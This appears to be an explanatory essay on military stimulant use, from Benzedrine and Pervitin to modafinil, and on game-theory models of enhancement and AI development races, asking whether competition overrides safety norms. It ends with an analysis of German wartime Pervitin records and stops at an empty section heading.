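# Military stimulants and cognitive enhancement: did competition override safety, and what does the record suggest about AI restraint?

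## The drugs, the rules and how to tell whether a race overrode safety

Military stimulants are drugs that armed forces give to healthy people to keep them awake and alert on duty. The main ones are amphetamine, which British and American forces used in the Second World War under the brand name Benzedrine; methamphetamine, a close relative whose German brand was Pervitin; and modafinil, a newer drug with a different chemistry. American aircrew call such drugs "go pills" and the sedatives that help them sleep afterwards "no-go pills". All three stimulants count as cognitive enhancement, which means using a drug or device to improve or preserve attention, memory or judgement in someone who is not ill.

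The history of military stimulants bears on whether competition forces a developer or state to pursue a risky AI capability once its rivals do. Armies at war are about as competitive as organisations get, and the drugs they issued carried medical risks. If competition reliably overrides caution, the record since the 1930s should contain clear cases. These take some care to identify, because an army can have reasons to issue a stimulant that are unrelated to the enemy's drug use.

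### What the drugs do to people

Nerve cells that release dopamine and noradrenaline help keep the brain awake. Normally a transporter protein soon pumps the released messenger back into the cell, which ends the signal. Amphetamine blocks this transport for both messengers and also drives extra dopamine out of the cell's internal stores (Szabadi, 2025, *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*). Dopamine also governs reinforcement, the process that makes people repeat whatever rewarded them, so a drug that wakes people up this way can also be addictive. Methamphetamine works similarly but has less effect on the body outside the brain. Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter too, but Wisor (2013), in *Modafinil as a Catecholaminergic Agent*, describes its action there as exceptionally weak, and pharmacologists still understand only part of how it works.

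All three drugs last a long time. Dextroamphetamine, the form of amphetamine that American forces use today, takes 45 to 60 minutes to act and has a half-life of about ten hours, which is the time the body needs to clear half a dose. Those figures come from *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's guide for US Navy flight surgeons. Methamphetamine lasts about as long. Modafinil peaks two to four hours after absorption and has a half-life of 9 to 14 hours, according to *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, caffeine's half-life is four to six hours.

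Dextroamphetamine may disrupt sleep long after the last dose. The Navy's schedule allows a 5 mg tablet, a second after 15 minutes if the pilot needs it, and then one every two hours up to 30 mg a day. A pilot who takes all six tablets as fast as the schedule permits takes the last a little over eight hours after the first, with roughly 22 mg then in the body (ignoring absorption time). Ten hours later, about 11 mg remains, slightly more than two fresh tablets. According to the guide, insomnia is expected only if aircrew take a dose within two hours of sleeping, which seems optimistic after the full daily dose. The guide also includes a rule of thumb that a drug for prolonged daily use should have a half-life of no more than about six hours. Dextroamphetamine's is about ten, which is one good reason to keep it for occasional missions.

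Lost sleep is a harm in its own right, because none of these drugs removes the need for sleep. They hold off the symptoms while the sleep debt grows. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a systematic review in which repeated doses of modafinil failed to stop mental performance from declining during a long period without sleep.

Dependence is the best-known danger of amphetamines. With repeated use, the brain's reinforcement circuit adapts. Some effects weaken, so users need more, while sensitivity to others increases, which may drive craving. High or prolonged dosing can bring paranoia and psychosis, and *A Comprehensive Review of Current and Emerging Treatments for Narcolepsy Type 1* also lists heart rhythm disturbances. The Navy's doctors expected few side effects from supervised doses of 5 to 10 mg. At higher doses, they listed euphoria, loss of appetite, raised blood pressure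 and "channelized attention", a tendency to fix on one thing, as possible effects.

Specialists disagree about whether modafinil is addictive. Szabadi says it has no addictive potential, arguing that it promotes wakefulness without affecting reinforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's warning that the drug's effects "may lead to abuse or dependence". Wisor's phrase, "relatively low abuse potential", seems the safest summary.

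Modafinil may make tired pilots worse at judging their own performance. Baranski and Pigeau found that sleep-deprived people on modafinil overestimated how well they were performing, most markedly two to four hours after a dose, while people on dextroamphetamine judged themselves accurately. Van Cutsem and colleagues studied eleven Belgian student pilots who stayed awake for one night on modafinil and another on a placebo. The pilots' ratings of their own performance tracked their reaction times on the placebo but not on modafinil. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the older finding.

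People also react differently to the same tablet, so a commander can't assume that a dose that suits one pilot will suit the next. Among the Belgian students, those who gained most from modafinil at one test tended to gain most at the others, with a consistency score of 0.90 out of 1. Each student took the drug on only one night, so the score alone can't show that the pattern would hold on another occasion. Earlier studies by other teams did find repeatable differences, and some traced them to genes that affect how the brain breaks down dopamine.

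### Restoring a tired person, or improving a rested one

The Navy guide separates "performance maintenance" from "performance enhancement", and most military doctors make much the same distinction. Maintenance, or restoration, means bringing a tired person back towards rested performance, while enhancement would lift a rested person above it. The same 5 mg tablet can do either, depending on whether the person taking it is tired or rested.

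Nearly all military use of these drugs aims to restore performance lost to fatigue, because that is where they help most. *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations* (Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum, 1997) reports that amphetamine improved rested volunteers' performance by about 5% on most mental tasks, but brought sleep-deprived people back to normal levels. A trained pilot already flies well when rested, but may be asleep by four in the morning after circling since midnight. The Navy's doctors call sleeping "the ultimate failure of performance". Their guide places the low point of the daily cycle between three and six in the morning and identifies uneventful patrols as the riskiest missions, because enemy fire keeps people awake without drugs.

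Fatigue also kills people and wrecks aircraft. In *Stimulant Use as a Fatigue Countermeasure in Aviation*, Ehlert and Wilson (2021) cite a review that attributed about 3.9% of US Air Force mishaps to fatigue. Nearly a quarter of these were classed as severe, and together they cost $2.1 billion in medical expenses and property damage. An air force might therefore adopt go pills as a safety measure, and several have defended them on those grounds.

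Pilots sometimes cross the line between restoring performance and enhancing it on their own. According to the Navy guide, some American F-15 pilots in the 1991 Gulf War took the pill on the way out, hoping to fly better than usual, though most saved it for the early morning hours. Restoring individual pilots can also enhance the whole force, because a squadron whose tired crews can fly safely for another six hours gets more missions out of the same people. Its commander may be tempted to plan on that basis. Cornum and colleagues, who favoured the drugs, acknowledged the worry that commanders would rely on stimulants instead of allowing reasonable rest. A military that says it only restores performance is therefore answering the charge that it builds supersoldiers, but it may still be using pills in place of sleep.

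### The usual safeguards

A safety norm here is any rule, medical warning or consent requirement that limits use to protect the user or others. Modern American practice has a fairly complete set of these norms, and the Navy guide of 2000 sets them out step by step.

- **Need.** Naps, flexible schedules and relief from routine duties come before any drug. Stimulants are for combat or exceptional operational necessity.
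- **Medical and command control.** The commanding officer authorises use after consulting the flight surgeon and the air wing commander. The flight surgeon issues the tablets and watches the crews.
- **Ground test.** Each aviator takes a trial dose on a day without flying and records any reaction, so that an unusual response shows up on the ground.
- **Dose and supply limits.** The ceiling is 30 mg of dextroamphetamine in 24 hours. The surgeon hands out enough for one or two flights and collects the leftovers when operations end.
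- **Voluntary use.** The aviator signs a consent form and may refuse without punishment, although a commander may then judge that person unfit for the mission, a catch that matters for the law of consent.
- **Rest afterwards.** Aircrew need at least four to five hours of sleep a day to keep going. Anyone who takes a sedative to get it may not plan, brief or fly for six or seven hours, depending on the drug.

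Similar rules were still in place a quarter of a century later. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that every US service kept aviators' use voluntary, limited the amounts and had flight surgeons monitor it. It found no policy covering the whole Department of Defense, so each service decides who qualifies. In the 2021 edition of the same briefing, it noted that Air Force commands restricted stimulants to pilots of fighters, bombers and certain reconnaissance aircraft.

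Other forces in other decades had fewer of these protections, and some had almost none. Ehlert and Wilson describe stimulant use in the Second World War as largely without oversight. It is harder to say that a race overrode safety when a force had few safety rules to set aside.

### Four questions to ask of each case

In an enhancement race, each side adopts an enhancement, or loosens its limits on one, because a rival has done so or seems about to. Game theorists can work out when a rival's drug use would make it rational to follow, but evidence is needed to tell whether anyone did follow for that reason. Four questions help to sort that evidence.

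1. Was a safety norm in place?
2. Did the people who made the decision know of a rival's use, or fear it?
3. Did they loosen the norm for that reason, rather than because of new evidence or their own operational need?
4. Did the force keep the norm in practice?

A case counts as a race overriding safety only if the first three answers are yes. The last question covers a different failure, in which the rule remains in place but medics hand out tablets in large numbers anyway. A race might still be the cause, if commanders ignored the practice because they feared falling behind, but it could just as well be ordinary wartime laxity, and we need evidence to tell which.

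The question about motive matters most and is the hardest to answer. Every decision in a war responds to an enemy in some sense. If a force lengthens its patrols to catch submarines and gives the crews Benzedrine to keep them awake, it is responding to the enemy but not to the enemy's drug policy, so under this test the decision counts as operational need. Somebody could fairly object that this is too strict, since the pressure to win is itself competition and can wear down caution even when the enemy has no stimulant of its own. That is a good reason to record operational pressure separately instead of treating it as harmless. But the two pressures call for different remedies. An enemy's promise to give up stimulants would end a race in stimulants, but a crew on a 17-hour flight would still have to stay awake.

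An argument can use competitive language without responding to a particular rival. When Cornum and colleagues argued that the US Air Force should lift its ban on amphetamine, they wrote that "war is not a sporting event" and that a force should seek every advantage, but they named no current rival whose pilots were taking the drug. They based their case on tired aircrew and on what they saw as a good safety record. An official who already wants a drug programme may also cite the enemy's because it makes a good argument. Evidence that officials changed their minds after news of a rival arrived is therefore stronger than a mention of the rival. If the surviving records don't mention a rival, that doesn't rule out competition, because many wartime papers are lost or were never written.

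Three other explanations deserve a hearing each time.

Troops get tired whether or not a rival uses stimulants. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American B-2 bombers flew missions that averaged 16.9 hours from one base and 35.3 hours from another, according to *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004). If fatigue drives the policy, stimulant use should rise as missions get longer and run later into the night, whatever the other side does.

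Demand from users leaves different evidence, namely requests sent up the chain of command before any order comes down. In the foreword to the Navy guide, for example, the Surgeon General of the Navy wrote that the fleet's own request for stimulants and sedatives had prompted the guide, and mentioned British and German wartime use only as precedent. Van Cutsem and colleagues likewise ran their modafinil study in response to operational needs of the Belgian Air Force.

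Drug marketing is the most easily overlooked explanation for military stimulant use. Amphetamine went on sale by prescription in the United States in 1937, and within a year doctors were prescribing it widely. An army that adopts a drug doctors already prescribe to civilians may be following civilian practice. Signs of marketing's influence would include free samples, manufacturer-funded trials, or adoption soon after a commercial launch.

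The explanations can overlap, and in wartime they usually will. The question of restraint depends on whether the decision would have been the same if the rival had abstained.

### Timeline, 1938 to 2026

The dates below include both approvals and restrictions, because approvals alone would make the history look like a steady loosening of the rules. American troops had access to amphetamine in the Second World War, although Cornum and colleagues repeated a report that they did not. The final entry, from *Pentagon demands human performance data from services in fitness overhaul* (Seck, 2026), concerns fitness policy in general.

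| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1938 | Pervitin goes on sale in Germany |
| 1939–1945 | German and Japanese forces issue methamphetamine; British and American forces issue Benzedrine |
| 1941 | Germany places Pervitin under its narcotics law |
| 1960 | US Strategic Air Command approves limited use of amphetamine |
| 1962 | US Tactical Air Command does the same |
| 1991 | The French army lets its doctors prescribe modafinil to pilots and mechanics in the Gulf War; in March the US Air Force chief of staff ends the use of in-flight medication |
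| 2000 | The US Navy publishes its guide to stimulants and sedatives for aircrew |
| 2003 | The US Air Force approves modafinil for certain missions |
| 2011 | Singapore's air force approves modafinil |
| 2025 | The Congressional Research Service lists dextroamphetamine as available in all US services and modafinil in the Air Force |
| 2026 | The Pentagon begins a yearlong effort to unify the services' approach to fitness and human performance |

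## Theory: when rivalry leads armed forces to accept a harmful drug

Whether a rival changes an army's decision about a stimulant depends on how much the drug helps regardless of any rival, how much advantage it gives over an enemy, and how much it harms the people who take it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these factors combine.

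### A simple game between two armed forces

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two hostile forces each choose whether to issue or withhold a stimulant. Issuing it brings a benefit *a* that doesn't depend on having a rival, such as fewer crashes from fatigue. If only one side issues it, that side also gains an advantage *b* and the other loses *b*. If both do, the advantages cancel. Issuing the drug also does harm *h* to a force's own people, for example through dependence. The table shows the net result for one force.

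| This force's choice | Other side withholds | Other side issues |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −*b* |
| Issue | *a* + *b* − *h* | *a* − *h* |

Issuing the drug gives a side *a* + *b* − *h* instead of 0 if the other side withholds it, and *a* − *h* instead of −*b* if the other side issues it. The difference is *a* + *b* − *h* either way, so each side issues the drug whenever *a* + *b* > *h*.

Without a rival, *b* is zero, and a force would issue the drug only if *a* > *h*. Rivalry therefore changes the decision only when *a* < *h* < *a* + *b*. If *h* is below that range, the force would issue the drug even without a rival, and if *h* is above it, the force would not issue the drug at all.

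| *a* | *b* | *h* | Both withhold | Only one issues | Both issue | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 each | issuer 2, other −3 | −1 each | Both issue and end up worse off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 each | issuer 4, other −3 | 1 each | Both issue and end up better off |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 each | issuer −2, other −3 | −5 each | Both withhold |

With *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, the drug is useless except for getting ahead of an enemy. Each side issues it, the advantages cancel, and both are left with the harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here, both sides would be better off with a ban that both obeyed.

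If *a* rises to 2, both forces still issue the tablets, but now because the fatigue benefit alone exceeds the harm. An air force with no enemy would issue them too, and a ban would leave each side worse off by 1. Two armies may therefore adopt the same drug in the same years without rivalry being the reason.

With *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 5, the enemy's possible advantage is unchanged, but the drug does too much harm to be worth issuing in response. A force whose enemy issues it loses 3 by refraining and 5 by issuing it too. Each force therefore does better to refrain even if the other does not, so no treaty is needed.

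In the game, a force's best choice never depends on the enemy's drug policy, which supports the objection that the previous section's test of motive is too strict. A force with *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1 will issue the drug even if it knows the enemy has none, because it wants the lead.

Officials have reason to respond to the enemy's use of a drug if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a force gains only 1 if it alone issues the drug but loses 3 if it alone abstains, with *a* = 0 and *h* = 2. While the enemy withholds the drug, issuing it would leave the force at −1, so it withholds too. Once the enemy issues it, the force ends up at −2 if it follows and −3 if it abstains, so it follows. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side hears about the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and reliable assurance that the enemy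 is abstaining would be enough to keep both sides from issuing the drug. Officials who hear that the enemy uses a drug may also conclude that it works, and raise their own estimates of *a* or *b*.

The same comparison applies to individual safety rules. Suppose the first tablets of the day give an advantage of *b* = 3 and a harm of *h* = 1, while tablets beyond the daily limit would add 1 to the advantage and 3 to the harm. A force competing with a rival would then issue the drug but still enforce the limit. So evidence that competition made an army adopt a stimulant does not by itself show that competition made it drop a safeguard.

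### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armies also choose how careful to be, which a yes-or-no game leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an influential model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but wrote that the model could apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random with equal likelihood from anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't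 care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning every precaution, which matters little if capabilities range from 0 to 50. For stimulants, μ would be high if battles depended mainly on aircraft, training and fuel, and hardly at all on wakefulness. That would mean a small *b* in the simple game.

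Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is short when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
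3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and that win is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*.
4. Gain and cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

More enmity and more teams both lower the equilibrium safety level, and a greater role for skill raises it. The paper repeats the exercise for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

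| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information usually makes things worse. Teams with no information about capability all choose the same level of safety, but a team that knows it is weak will take more risk to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level no higher than its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a close second forces it to cut corners.

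There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the last row shows. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to drugs. It assumes that a team never loses more in a disaster than a win is worth, whereas the harm *h* from a drug can be far larger than the advantage *b*. It also assumes that each team chooses only once and cannot see and respond to what its rivals do. Later authors changed both assumptions.

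### When the harm can outweigh the prize

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) objected that the earlier model leaves out the incentives behind players' investment decisions. In their game, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most important tasks. The first to reach AGI gets a reward *A*, and the other gets a smaller reward *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

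Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 when *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. If the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is 3, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to go slowly or for both to accelerate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country benefits from cooperating if it can rely on the other to do the same.

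In the RAND game, holding back alone isn't worthwhile even when *c* is very large. Once the rival accelerates, both countries suffer *c* whether or not the other country accelerates too, so going slowly doesn't reduce the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which a catastrophe common to both sides cancels out of the decision and they race however large it is. The drug game differs because *h* falls on the issuer's own people, so a force that withholds the drug avoids the harm whatever its enemy does.

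Even when both sides share the risk of a disaster, one side can still benefit from restraint on its own if its caution makes the disaster less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the earlier model to let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. Two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing makes a state more likely to lose but lowers the overall risk, because a pausing state that wins causes no catastrophe, while a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing one.

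The result depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be (*C*), on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The paper's formulas give thresholds for *C* of about 1.6 and 8.9 when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of its two levels of technological uncertainty. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is then less sure that racing would win. If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

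Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could serve a state's own interests. That follows from the model, but a *C* of 1.6 or 8.9 is only a point on the model's scale, and officials would have to decide where a real catastrophe falls on it.

### When rivals can watch each other

Information looks more useful once players can act on it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but discovering a narrow gap can make the race more dangerous. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

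*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) goes further by letting two firms respond to each other over time. The firms develop a technology whose risk grows as it advances, and either can stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit. If detection is slow enough, it can become rational for both firms never to stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection isn't always better, though, because at middling levels of trust it can lead a firm that would otherwise have stopped first to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

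In their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, only pacing is when the danger is high, and either can happen in between. Firms that can hide their progress for a while find it harder to hold back together, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

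The drug game shows the same effect, since an army at war decides about stimulants repeatedly. Suppose both sides withhold the drug on the understanding that one breach ends the arrangement for good. With *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, a side that cheats gains 2 now and then loses 1 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. If the other side needs one extra round to detect the cheating, that chance must be at least 82%. Wartime secrecy delays detection, so it makes mutual restraint harder regardless of how hostile the two sides are.

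### How much difference one abstainer makes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The drug game has a similar trap when *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1.

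*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons AI labs go too fast. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In a scenario with three labs, racing takes them through a critical stage of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. Removing the contest second closes less of the gap, so its average share over both orders is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second. The numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism.

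In the same model, one lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. The prize in Gan's model corresponds to *b*. The second cause has no equivalent in the drug game, where each force bears all of *h*. An army that abstains alone therefore at least fully protects its own people.

### Klerx's model of military human enhancement

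Game theorists have written far more about AI races than about military drugs. An exception is *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement* (Klerx, 2025), a chapter in a volume from the Austrian armed forces' defence academy. It covers human enhancement broadly, including drugs, implants and genetic changes.

In Klerx's model, two rival powers each have a budget of 1 per period, which they can divide between AI and human enhancement. The spending adds to their capability in each field. At the end, a power receives α if its lead in AI exceeds a threshold and β if its lead in enhancement does. Klerx then subtracts *C*, a single figure for the costs and associated risks of the whole effort.

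The final payoff rewards enhancement only for putting a power ahead, which amounts to setting *a* to zero. A drug that prevented crashes on both sides would therefore earn neither side anything. Klerx allows optional payoffs along the way that depend on a power's own capability, and these could include the benefit of fewer crashes. The budget may not suit stimulants, since tablets are cheap and an air force need not give up an AI programme to buy them.

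Klerx writes that when each side fears the other's advantage, both may over-invest and suffer for it. He likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, but his payoffs alone don't produce one. If each power chooses only whether to fund enhancement, a lone investor who gets far enough ahead earns β. If both invest, neither has a lead and each loses *C*. But a power that stays out while its rival invests gets 0, because the formula has no penalty for falling behind, so it does better to stay out than to match its rival. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a loss for the side left behind, like the −*b* in the drug game, that is larger than *C*.

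The chapter includes a historical overview of military innovations, but Klerx puts no data or estimates into the game and doesn't solve it for particular values. Klerx suggests one possible extension, a separate penalty for pushing too fast that would cover the side effects of enhancement. That penalty would matter most for safety. Without it, the model is a list of things to consider in an enhancement race and can't show whether such a race would override medical caution.

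### What the models leave open

None of these models measures *a*, *b* or *h* for a real drug. Accident records bear on *a*, laboratory and simulator trials on *b*, and medical records on *h*. Harm may be the hardest to count, because dependence can outlast the war and show up in civilian hospitals. The three quantities also need a common unit, so someone must decide how many prevented crashes offset one addicted pilot, and two honest officials could disagree about that from the same evidence.

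Officials also act on their estimates of these values, which may be wrong. Take a drug with *a* = 0, *b* = 3 and a true harm of 5. If doctors on both sides put the harm at 1, both forces issue it and both lose 5. Better medical information would end this without any agreement between the enemies, even though it looks like a race from outside. A commander who knows the true harm but gives soldiers' later health only half weight will treat *h* as 2.5 and also issue the drug. Officials may also overrate the advantage. A drug with *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 1 isn't worth issuing, but officials who think *b* is 3 will issue it.

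Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this kind of argument about AI in *Against racing to AGI*, contending that people who favour racing underestimate its risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. Small changes in belief can also change which game the players think they are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, calculates when the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% chance of disaster. Two governments that estimated the chance at 8% and 12% would therefore disagree about whether a treaty could hold without enforcement.

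People may not make these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Like *h*, this risk fell on the player who took it. Players facing a 90% maximum chose the unsafe move about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. These last two results came from exploratory analyses of 338 people, after the planned tests had found no effect, and nobody's health was at stake. If generals behave like these players, though, news of an enemy's drug could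 lead them to accept one even when the news doesn't change their best choice.

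## German and Japanese records: mass issue of methamphetamine and attempts to restrict it

German forces were the first to use a synthetic stimulant on a large scale, so their records are an obvious place to look for evidence that an army set safety aside. The records are harder to use to test whether armies raced each other to adopt stimulants, because the first force to adopt one has no rival to catch up with.

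### A pharmacy drug first

Temmler, a Berlin drug company, began selling Pervitin in the winter of 1937–38. *How Methamphetamine Became Part of Nazi Military Strategy* (Andreas, 2020) reports that Temmler's head of pharmacology, Fritz Hauschild, had known about American Benzedrine since athletes used it at the 1936 Berlin Olympics. Pervitin therefore had a foreign rival from the start, but the rivalry was commercial.

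Temmler advertised aggressively, and customers needed no prescription. They could buy chocolates containing 14 mg of methamphetamine, nearly five times the dose in the 3 mg tablets that soldiers later carried. The historians Stephen Snelders and Toine Pieters, whose work Psychiatric Times summarises, found that demand from ordinary users did much to spread the drug. Students, housewives and professionals took it to fight tiredness or gain confidence. It was also cheap. In 1942, 200 tablets cost about 7 Reichsmarks, or roughly $40 in today's money.

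Otto Ranke, who directed the German army's institute of defence physiology, saw a military use for Pervitin, a methamphetamine tablet. He had students at the Military Medical Academy in Berlin solve maths and logic problems through the night and until four the next afternoon. Pervitin kept them awake, but their test results were mixed, according to extracts from Norman Ohler's book *Blitzed* on the reading site Douban. The trials also fell short of modern standards of consent, because researchers never told many of the subjects what they were taking. They had to stop the first experiments early when students complained of palpitations. Some students made off with tablets to help them study for exams.

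The tests helped make Pervitin fashionable among young medical officers, who began taking more and more of it, as Literary Hub's *The Doctor Who Made Addicts of the Nazis*, an extract from the same book, describes. Ranke, the army's leading advocate of the drug, then cancelled another experiment planned for 1939, warned his fellow directors about addiction and urged them to forbid Pervitin at the Academy altogether. Less than a week before the war, he wrote to a senior army doctor that the drug was a "double-edged sword", since the army could not restrict it to emergencies.

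### From Poland to the stimulant decree

Medical officers gave Pervitin to men of one tank division during the occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1938. The army tested it on a much larger scale during the invasion of Poland in September 1939, starting with military drivers. Commanders often described the effects as "extraordinary" in their reports.

By then many soldiers were getting the drug for themselves. The future novelist Heinrich Böll, stationed in Poland, asked his family in Cologne to post him some in November 1939 and twice more in 1940. Ulrich quotes the letters in *The Nazi Death Machine* (*Der Spiegel*, 2005). When Ranke visited the western front in October 1939, he found that a large share of the officers carried Pervitin and that everyone he asked spoke well of it. In December he wrote in his war diary that the army no longer had to decide whether to use the drug, only how to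 get its use back under control. Many men were taking it without medical supervision. Ranke asked for written instructions, but the army issued none for another four months.

Ranke was by this time a regular user himself. *High Hitler. Drugs in the Third Reich* (Ohler, 2015), published in English as *Blitzed*, quotes diaries and letters in which he recorded headaches, bad nights and a depression. In January 1940 he nevertheless assured a colleague that no one had observed permanent damage even from very high doses. This was weak evidence about long-term harm, because the drug had been on sale for only two years and Ranke was taking it to get through his work.

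The army issued its instructions on 17 April 1940, just over three weeks before the attack on France and the Low Countries. Ranke drafted them and the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, signed them. The decree went to about a thousand army doctors and several hundred corps doctors, among others. It opened by citing the experience of Poland, where overcoming fatigue had sometimes decided the outcome. It then stated that when sleep could endanger an operation, preventing it might matter more than any harm from lost sleep.

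The decree set the standard dose at one tablet a day. At night a soldier could take two in quick succession and one or two more after three or four hours, up to a maximum of 12 mg. In exceptional cases doctors could keep men awake for more than 24 hours. The decree also listed a belligerent mood as a possible sign of poisoning.

The decree both approved Pervitin and set the first limits on its use, although its wording makes it easy to mistake for the moment when the army abandoned caution. Soldiers had already been using the drug for months with no army-wide rules. Four days before the decree, the army's medical inspector had given Brauchitsch a briefing whose title also combined approval with restriction, in the phrase "cautious but necessary use in special circumstances". According to *Psychiatric Times*, the High Command never ordered doctors to dose the troops en masse, because it recognised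 that men reacted differently to the drug.

### Thirty-five million tablets in proportion

Between April and July 1940, the German army and air force received more than 35 million tablets of Pervitin and Isophan, a slightly modified version made by Knoll. This is the most quoted figure on the subject, but sources describe it differently. Ohler told DW that the army ordered the tablets before the attack for the soldiers advancing on France. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* gives more than 35 million as the number issued by 1941. The April-to-July account is Ulrich's and is the most specific. France signed an armistice on 22 June, so any tablets shipped in July came too late to help defeat it.

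Germany had just under 3 million soldiers facing the western Allies. Spread evenly, the shipment comes to about 12 tablets per soldier, or 35 mg of methamphetamine over four months. The US Navy's later guide allowed a pilot nearly that much dextroamphetamine in one day.

The tablets were not spread evenly among soldiers. At the full night dose of four tablets, the shipment would cover almost 9 million doses, or about three nights for each soldier. If only one soldier in ten took them, each user would have had enough for 29 nights, which is heavy use. Tank crews and drivers probably took far more than clerks, but the total alone doesn't show how much more, and some of the tablets must have stayed in storage.

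An army with 12 small tablets per man for four months was not continuously drugged, although a few divisions could have been for the days that mattered most. This rules out the most dramatic accounts, such as the historian Shelby Stanton's claim, quoted by Andreas, that the "whole damn army was hopped up" during the Blitzkrieg, the fast armoured campaigns of 1939 and 1940.

### The attempts to restrict it

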